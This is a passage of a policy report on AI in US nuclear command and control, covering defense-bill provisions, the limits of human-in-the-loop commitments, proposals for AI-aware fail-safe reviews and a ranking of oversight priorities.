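Most of the newer rules on military AI apply to the whole Pentagon and cover NC3 only as part of it. The fiscal 2026 act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Many aim to speed up adoption, while others call for standards (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes several provisions that bear on integrity. The Pentagon must write a security policy for all the AI it uses, covering counterfeit parts, unauthorized access, jailbreaks and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from). A new team must develop a common framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance, testing and security. A task force must build "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where the military can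 train and try out AI.

The act also requires the defense secretary to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain red teams that support weapons testing by looking for flaws. Another provision bars the Pentagon from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but allows waivers for purposes such as research and evaluation.

These rules are sensible, but a department-wide standard has to suit both payroll software and missile warning. A model that is wrong once in a thousand times might be acceptable for payroll but not for missile warning. Nuclear systems would need a stricter standard, and the provisions that the Congressional Research Service describes don't call for one.

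### The fiscal 2027 bill

The next defense act might turn part of the policy on AI into a prohibition. The version the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would ban using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023.

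The bill was not yet law on December 8, 2026. The House had passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text and the House released a version, but the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The provisions here come from the committee versions of May and June, and negotiators can change or drop any of them before a final vote.

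The ban would mainly bind future governments, because hardly anyone in the American debate wants a computer to order a strike, although two writers called for a US Dead Hand in 2019. That has some value, since a President can replace a posture review but can't repeal a law without Congress. The ban would be narrow, however, because it would still allow AI to assess warnings or recommend a strike as long as a person made the decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), would apply at an earlier step by banning AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons. The committee did not adopt that ban.

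Less noticed parts of the Senate committee's text could do more to protect the integrity of launch control. They would require autonomous weapons and military AI systems to let operators supervise them, stop them and switch to manual control. The Pentagon would have to test the systems against opponents who adapt, and keep a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Such a record might have helped the Air Force, which identified a cheap check for loose circuit cards in 1998 and then lost contact with fifty missiles in 2010. The extent to which these requirements would apply to NC3 depends on which systems the final law covers. Software that only summarizes warnings might not be covered, because it is neither a weapon nor autonomous in the usual sense.

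The House committee's version pointed in other directions. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026), it would:

- forbid any reduction in the alert level of the ICBM force
- set up an Air Force center to oversee the integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities
- replace a report every two years on plans for nuclear weapons and their command system with one every four years

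The first would rule out one way to give a President more time to check a warning. The second could manage the risks of shared networks or add to them, depending on whether the center has the authority to refuse a connection.

In a report accompanying its bill, the House committee also required a briefing on the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems, with attention to cyber threats and drones. The wording closely follows the 2022 order for an independent review, but a briefing from the Pentagon about its own efforts is a much weaker check.

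A draft from the House's strategic forces subcommittee shows how easily integrity can be overlooked. The draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, called for a briefing on using several commercial satellite companies for "no-fail missions", including NC3 aircraft. The briefing was to cover six topics, including operational benefits, cost savings and industry readiness, but not cybersecurity. The same draft did include cybersecurity in a briefing on satellite links for missile defense.

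### Why a human in the loop is not enough

The best-known official promise about nuclear AI is that people will stay in control. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for every step that is "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a political commitment with no way to check that either side keeps it.

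The posture review's promise is broader than the one Biden and Xi made, because the word "informing" covers the work that comes before a decision. It is also broader than the list in section 1638. But it guarantees only that a person takes part, not that the information they see is true. If a fault makes the warning screens show a convincing but false attack, the officers, the President and the crews can all follow every rule and still start a nuclear war.

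The chance that a false warning reaches the President is the chance that the machines produce one, multiplied by the chance that the people who review it accept it. A promise to keep humans in the loop ensures that people review the warning, but does not limit how likely they are to accept a false one. If their only evidence is the machine's own output, they could accept almost every false warning and so add almost no protection.

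People have stopped false warnings, as American officers did in 1979 and 1980 and Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. In each case, they had some reason for doubt that did not come from the faulty display. Human control is very valuable under those conditions, so a useful promise of human control would include a second source of evidence, enough time to consult it, and the freedom to report that the data look wrong.

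The promise works better against false orders than against false warnings of attack, because crews can independently check an order against the codes in their safes, but the President has no such code for checking a radar track.

### The proposal for reviews that cover AI

The Nuclear Threat Initiative argued in September 2026 that all countries with nuclear weapons need a new generation of fail-safe reviews that account for AI. It also regards the debate about human control as too narrow, because AI can influence a nuclear decision through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and the wider information that leaders receive, much of which lies outside NC3. AI can also shorten the time for a decision so much that people have to rely on it to keep up.

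According to the proposal, three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold.

One assumption is that systems behave largely as designed. The false alarms of 1980 showed that this was already doubtful for ordinary software, but engineers could at least say what the device should have sent. A learned system may have no detailed design to compare its behavior with.

Another is that human judgment remains central. Earlier reviewers could see from an organization chart who made each decision. If officers routinely accept an AI's assessment, the software is in effect making the judgment, and the chart won't show it. Reviewers would have to watch officers at work and see what they do when the software is wrong.

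The third is that the government can adequately test and validate a technology before relying on it. James Gosler doubted this about microcontrollers in the 1980s, and machine-learning systems are even harder to test.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants governments to understand where and how they use AI and what vulnerabilities it may create. A review would therefore have to begin with an inventory of AI uses, covering both NC3 and the intelligence and planning tools that feed it. For each use, reviewers could trace which decisions depend on the output, whether anyone can check it against independent evidence, and what happens if it is wrong or missing. They would also need to examine the supplier, since commercial companies lead most AI development and governments control little of it.

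This is more demanding than a ban on AI launch decisions, but it addresses the more likely failures. An early review could influence designs while changes are still easy to make. Much of this AI is still only planned, so a review now might find little, but a nearly empty inventory would be reassuring.

### Secrecy, cost and change

Secrecy limits who can carry out a review as well as who can read it. Reviewers need clearances, knowledge of nuclear operations and knowledge of advanced AI, and few people have all three. Many of those who do will have worked for the organizations under review or their contractors.

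Officials have a strong case for withholding details, since a list of flaws would help an enemy. Even a commander's stated degree of confidence could do harm if it was low. But Congress could require a fail-safe review to be submitted in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary. Under another section of the U.S. Code, a President considering a large unilateral change in the nuclear stockpile must first complete a posture review and submit it in that form. The public part of a fail-safe review could give its scope, its authors and how many of its recommendations remain open.

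Cost is harder to judge because no one has published an estimate for a review of this kind. The work would take time from the testers and engineers who are bringing new systems into service. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check military AI, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's budget by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. If both happened, the law would require tests that the office might not have the staff to do well. In the fiscal 2024 act, Congress grouped NC3 spending into a single program and required a yearly assessment of the budget, which makes it easier to see whether a review's recommendations were funded.

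The most difficult problem is that a review describes a system on a particular date. If reports appear at regular intervals, the latest one is on average half an interval old, which is six months for a yearly assessment, one year for a report every two years, and two years for a report every four. Anthropic released three versions of its Mythos model in less than five months of 2026. After a reviewer approved one version, the supplier could easily replace it before the report reached Congress.

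The risks of small changes also add up. If a supplier updates a system once a month and each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious error, the chance of at least one such error is about 11% in a year (1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>) and 38% in four years (1 − 0.99<sup>48</sup>). These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an approval should not automatically last until the next scheduled review.

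The military could freeze the approved version, but that would leave known flaws unfixed. A better rule would make approval lapse whenever the model, its data or its connections changed in a way that could affect a warning or an order. The old version would stay in service while engineers repeated a fixed set of tests on the new one. Urgent security repairs would need a faster route, with fewer tests and a temporary manual check. Someone outside the program should decide which changes are significant enough to end approval, because staff on a program that is behind schedule have a strong incentive to call a change minor.

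## Where public analysis should look first

Analysts outside the government cannot inspect launch control software, and officials keep most of their own findings secret. Outsiders therefore need subjects they can study using public evidence. In the 2020 study of the ICBM force, Borja argued that they should focus on priorities, design rules and repeated organizational failures, and leave particular flaws to people with access.

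Borja gives two reasons for public analysis to look first at an organization's priorities rather than at specific flaws. Looking for a specific flaw, such as an error in an operating system, is impractical without classified information. A finding may also be out of date once technicians fix the flaw, while an organization's priorities change more slowly and can show overseers where to look next.

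The second reason is weaker for missiles, because their known flaws tend to go unfixed much longer than those in office computers. This makes repair times worth studying, and outsiders can do so without knowing what the flaws are.

AI has strengthened the first reason, because only insiders can use a model to search launch control's code for flaws. But outsiders can still ask whether anyone fixes the flaws that insiders find.

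### How Borja studied the missile force

Borja drew on computer security, dependable computing and systems theory. Systems theory deals with failures that occur even though every part works as specified, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Borja asked what public documents show about the Air Force's practice on each of the six properties of a dependable system, from confidentiality to maintainability.

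The study then applied three rules for handling faults. An organization should prevent them where it can, keep a fault in one part from disabling the whole, and predict how many remain. The 2010 missile outage broke the first two rules. The program for the satellite terminals that corrupted emergency messages in tests broke the third, because its method for predicting faults was poor. The National Research Council had found the same weakness across the military and recommended dropping the standard method for predicting failures in electronic parts.

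Borja concluded that the ICBM force is "not well structured to mitigate certain future cybersecurity threats" and recommended ending launch on warning and favoring safety even if that somewhat reduces availability. Borja proposed no specific technical repairs, saying they are difficult to prescribe without classified data.

The method has limits, some of which Borja acknowledges. Much of the evidence concerns physical security, and good locks and codes do not prove that the computers are secure. The evidence for confidentiality is that details of the missiles' weaknesses are classified, which shows only that the Air Force tries to keep them secret. The study also infers a general problem from a handful of incidents, and the public hears about failures more often than successes. It covers only one part of the nuclear force and predates the AI models that find flaws.

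Even so, outsiders can do useful work with this approach. They could start with any of five subjects, each of which has supporters in the published literature.

### Warning data and decision support

Warning data is a reasonable place to start because people can work around a system they know has failed, but not one they wrongly trust. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) concludes that cyberattacks exploiting trust in data carry the greatest risk of escalation. Schneider also led the war game in which teams trusted their own exploits too much.

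Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Pentagon's AI center, would look beyond NC3. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he argues that AI in ordinary intelligence systems, sensors and networks could influence a nuclear decision without the leaders knowing. An error in one model could also grow as other models use its output. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

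An incident in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, illustrates the concern. An intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to write the report, and that the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship. The report was wrong. American forces came close to boarding the ship, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), which notes that the story rests on four anonymous sources.

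Biddle's claim that the incident could have led to human extinction is a stretch, because many decisions separate boarding a ship from nuclear war. It is also unclear how much the model contributed to the mistake, since The Straits Times attributes it to the analyst. But the incident supports Shanahan's main point, because a false report from an analyst's desk rather than a warning system nearly caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

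The case against starting here is that outsiders can see very little of today's warning software. Agahi describes a program, in development for the Space Force in 2024, that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Without its error rates, outsiders cannot tell whether it would reduce false alarms. Schneider complains that too much writing on cyber operations and nuclear stability rests on unfounded guesses about what attackers can do and how leaders would react. Public analysis of warning data would risk adding more such guesses.

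A sensible outside study would therefore examine how the Pentagon tests the software and its users rather than guess at error rates. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* says the stakes are much higher in early warning and decision support than in jobs such as modeling how warheads age. It proposes testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and attacking the system during tests to see how both the software and the people respond. Officials could keep the results secret and still say publicly whether they have run such tests.

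### Networks with other users

Schneider argues that a network's structure strongly affects how dangerous an attack on it would be. Sending everything through a few central points is efficient, but it makes those points valuable targets, and a country might be tempted to escalate deliberately by disabling them. Schneider also warns that networks shared by conventional and nuclear forces can cause misunderstandings, and that complexity makes accidents more likely.

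Connections between nuclear and conventional networks will probably multiply. Hays explains that new NC3 equipment must fit with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon effort to link sensors and forces across the military services. Hays also warns against letting nuclear safety slip in the process. According to Shanahan, the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a "staggering" number of other systems feed or could feed into the nuclear enterprise.

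Scholars disagree, however, about whether shared networks make escalation more or less likely. Some of the scholars Schneider reviews think countries behave more carefully when they depend on the same networks. Lindsay lists 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation, including through networks shared by conventional and nuclear forces, but rates only four as plausible because most of the others need many further assumptions.

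Outsiders would also need a map of the connections to study them well, which the government has good reason to keep secret. It would be more useful for them to ask who has the authority to refuse a connection, and whether anyone has ever refused one.

### Suppliers and commercial parts

The Defense Science Board, Blair, and Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer all called attention to the risk from suppliers. Analysts can study this risk through contracts, budget requests and audits. In 2018 the inspector general found that programs had skipped procedures for managing it. AI makes the risk more urgent because it makes flaws in commercial parts easier to find.

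Paperwork shows only whether the Pentagon followed its procedures. A program could complete every form and still install an altered chip. Lists of subcontractors are usually private, and an analyst who reconstructed one for a nuclear program would give a saboteur a list of companies to approach. Outsiders can more usefully study contracts, for example to see whether the Pentagon has the right to inspect a supplier's code.

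### Repairs and updates

Borja puts unusual emphasis on repair, insisting that the military should at least fix the vulnerabilities it already knows about. AI makes this more urgent by revealing more flaws.

The repair of flaws is a good subject for public study because analysts can discuss how long repairs take without discussing the flaws themselves. An auditor can report how long recommendations have stayed open, who is responsible for them and whether Congress funded the work, while keeping the content of the recommendations secret.

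The age of the oldest serious flaw would be more revealing than the average repair time. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program finds 100 flaws, fixes 95 of them in a month each and takes five years to fix each of the other five. Its average repair time is about four months ((95 × 1 + 5 × 60) ÷ 100), which sounds respectable even though five flaws stayed open for five years.

Most late repairs are harmless, which is an argument against starting with repair. A program might also close easy recommendations to improve its numbers, or rush an update and break something. Auditors would need to separate serious flaws from trivial ones and count a repair as finished only after someone has tested it.

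### Launch on warning as a computer risk

Borja's most far-reaching recommendation concerns the policy of launch on warning, which leaves people only minutes to notice a computer fault. Borja notes that ambiguous threats have sometimes reached a President.

The main advantage of changing the policy is that it would protect against faults no one has discovered, and more broadly than any improvement to a sensor or program could. An ICBM takes about thirty minutes to arrive from Russia. A President who waited that long after a false warning would learn from the absence of explosions that it was false, whatever its cause.

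Borja adds that readiness brings physical dangers. In 1980, leaking fuel caused an explosion that threw an American ICBM's warhead and parts of the missile out of the silo, though the warhead did not detonate. That missile used liquid fuel and today's Minuteman uses solid fuel, so the accident is weaker evidence about the present force than the computer failures are.

A President who waited through a real attack could lose the silo missiles and would have to send orders over whatever communications had survived. Ending launch on warning would therefore make the US depend less on accurate warning data and more on communication links that work after nuclear explosions. Supporters of prompt launch can fairly ask for evidence that those links would keep working.

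The change also would not stop a false order, and it would not have helped with the report on the Chinese ship, which had no thirty-minute deadline. Outsiders would find it hard to confirm that a new policy had changed what a President would do. Locks on the silos or the separate storage of warheads, which Borja also favors, would be firmer evidence.

### Ranking the five

A public ranking should compare subjects for oversight, such as how quickly the Air Force fixes the problems it finds. Questions like that will still be useful in decades. A ranking of components, such as the weakest radios or computers, would help an attacker choose a target and would go out of date after a few repairs.

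The scores below run from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They are judgments made for this report, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably set several of them a point higher or lower.

| Subject | How grave is a failure? | How much does AI change the risk? | What can the public record show? | Can oversight correct it? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair and updates | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 17 |
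| Warning data and decision support | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Suppliers and commercial parts | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Launch on warning | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 14 |
| Networks with other users | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |

Repair scores highest because AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws much more than their repair, and because Congress can set deadlines and pay for the work. Warning data scores high on severity because a convincing false warning could lead to a real launch order. The public record on warning data is better for 1980 than for the present.

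Launch on warning scores 5 for the public record because the policy and its timetable are openly debated. It scores only 2 for correction because the President controls the policy and the House committee's defense bill would forbid any reduction in the ICBM force's alert level. More generally, according to Torges, commanders tend to welcome safeguards that protect their own control, such as authentication of orders, and to resist those that constrain them. If that is right, the military will probably look after the protective safeguards on its own, while the constraining ones depend more on public pressure.

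According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts at a meeting it held with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, saw considerable room for policy to reduce the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3).

The order depends on which question matters most to the reader.

| Weighting | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| All questions equal | Repair (17), warning data (16), suppliers and launch on warning (14 each), networks (11) |
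| Gravity counts double | Warning data (21), repair (20), launch on warning (19), suppliers (17), networks (14) |
| Gravity counts triple | Warning data (26), launch on warning (24), repair (23), suppliers (20), networks (17) |
| Change from AI counts double | Repair (22), warning data (20), suppliers (18), launch on warning (16), networks (14) |
| Public record counts double | Repair (21), warning data and launch on warning (19 each), suppliers (17), networks (13) |
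| Correction counts double | Repair (22), warning data (20), suppliers (18), launch on warning (16), networks (14) |

Repair and warning data stay in the top two unless gravity is given triple weight, and the one-point gap between them is too small to mean much. Launch on warning's rank is much less stable. A reader who thought Congress could change that policy as easily as it can improve warning systems would raise launch on warning's last score from 2 to 4, which would tie it with warning data.

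Networks come last in every version, largely because outsiders can see too little of them to analyze them well. An independent review whose members have clearances would be well suited to studying them.

### What a released instruction revealed about testing

The Nautilus Institute, which obtained the 2011 warning instruction, has also shown how much can be learned from a partly censored document. In October 2018 it asked Strategic Command for documents on NC3 under the Freedom of Information Act. In November 2020 the command released a June 2020 instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems, with parts removed. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, March 2026) explains the text that remains.

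The instruction requires the military services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and do everything necessary in time. Where feasible, a test flight should begin with a practice order, so that it covers the whole sequence from message to weapon. Otherwise, the services may test the sequence in parts.

Hayes found that this probability does not enter the main calculation of whether a weapon will reach its target. That calculation multiplies four others:

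P(arrival) = P(survives until launch) × P(weapon works) × P(gets past defenses) × P(clears terrain)

To show why the omission matters, Hayes imagines a missile that works 90% of the time and a crew that receives and carries out an order 85% of the time. The chance that both happen is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, or about 77%, not 90%. The formula may suit planners who want to know what a weapon will do once the crew has acted, but it is misleading if someone takes the result as the reliability of the whole system.

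Hayes also found that each service may choose its own method for estimating how well its crews perform, subject to Strategic Command's approval, so the results are hard to compare. The instruction grades radio links between airborne command posts and missile sites as satisfactory at 99% connectivity and unacceptable below 96%, but does not explain how a poor grade should change the estimate for the crews.

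All these measures concern the "always" half of the always/never requirement. They estimate how often crews would act on a real order, not how reliably they would reject a false one. The instruction also lacks measures for the errors of AI programs and the integrity of data during a cyberattack. Hayes recommends adding such measures, and acknowledges that Strategic Command may have revised the document since 2020.

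Strategic Command withheld the required number of tests, the confidence levels and the thresholds for concern, and the reliability figures are also secret. The number of tests matters because it limits how much reliability the tests can demonstrate. Even if all *n* independent tests succeed, the true reliability could, with 95% confidence, be as low as 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. Twenty tests without a failure establish only that reliability is at least 86%, and it takes about 300 such tests to establish 99%.

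Testing alone cannot establish the "never" half. By the same arithmetic, the military would need about three million tests without a failure to show that crews would accept fewer than one false order in a million. Confidence that crews would reject false orders has to come mainly from the design, including separate codes and crews who must agree.

Even many peacetime tests might be a poor guide to wartime performance. Hayes cites a 1987 analysis in which Ashton Carter, later defense secretary, argued that no single probability could describe communications during a nuclear attack, because links would fail and perhaps recover as the attack went on. This supports Hayes's doubts about the official figures, but it also helps defenders of prompt launch, who worry about relying on those links after an attack.

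General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, expressed a similar unease in 2019. He told Congress that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months but could not effectively explain why the system worked so well.

Hayes also suggests that such figures could give a President false confidence and make nuclear use more likely. That is conjecture, because the instruction doesn't show that Presidents see the figures or rely on them. Hayes's more solid contribution is a set of questions for Congress, such as how many complete tests the services run each year and whether they repeat them after a major change in communications. Hayes raised these questions without identifying a flaw that anyone could exploit.

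### Does public analysis help adversaries?

Strategic Command argued for withholding even some unclassified parts of the instruction because, put together, they would reveal classified relationships. The argument is reasonable, and AI makes it stronger. A person might need months to connect details scattered across thousands of budget documents, while a language model can read them in much less time.

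The concern that public analysis could help attackers is weaker for the most capable adversaries. Russia and China have spies and large technical staffs, so a public study will seldom tell them much. Weaker attackers could learn more from one but would find it harder to use what they learned. Lindsay wrote in 2019, before AI made flaws easier to find, that the difficulty of secretly gaining remote control over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) "cannot be overstated".

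Critics of secrecy reply that it has concealed faults that nobody repaired. The loose circuit card behind the 2010 outage is their best American example. Because of secrecy, hardly anyone outside the Air Force could ask why the service had not followed all of its engineers' earlier advice, though secrecy did not cause the failure itself.

NORAD got its separate test center only after the false alarm of November 1979 became public, which suggests that outside attention can help. But the alarm itself might have persuaded officials even without publicity.

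The two sides are mostly talking about different information. Details of an unrepaired flaw help an attacker, and the public can do nothing useful with them. The number of overdue repairs is useful to Congress but gives an attacker little help in deciding where to look. Some facts fall in between, such as which program has the longest backlog. Auditors could give those to the defense committees at once and publish them after the repairs.

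### What to withhold, and whom to tell

Lindsay and Borja both describe only general kinds of weakness. Lindsay writes that going through particular vulnerabilities could reveal many more ways to escalate, but that doing so in a public paper would be unwise. Borja explains how priorities could leave weaknesses in the missile force but gives no instructions for exploiting them.

Responsible analysts withhold the location of an unrepaired flaw and any steps for exploiting it. They should also withhold combinations of public facts that point to the flaw, even if each fact is harmless on its own. There is no reason to print a detail that would help an attacker if the argument works without it.

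They should not test a suspicion on a live system either. Lindsay explains that a country may be unable to tell whether an intruder in its nuclear network is spying or preparing an attack. A curious researcher could cause the same alarm.

People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell its maintainers and publish after the maintainers have fixed it. Anthropic did this with the open-source flaws its models found. There is little public guidance on whom an outsider should tell about a flaw in launch control. The military service that runs the equipment is the natural first choice, because it can make the repair. If the service does not respond, the Pentagon's inspector general or cleared staff of the congressional defense committees could press it to act.

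The first message should say only that the analyst has a concern and needs a secure way to explain it. An analyst should also be careful with commercial AI services, because asking one about an undisclosed flaw would give the details to a private company before anyone had repaired it. Hayes used one such service, Perplexity, to help check the analysis of the testing instruction. This was safe because the government had already released the document.
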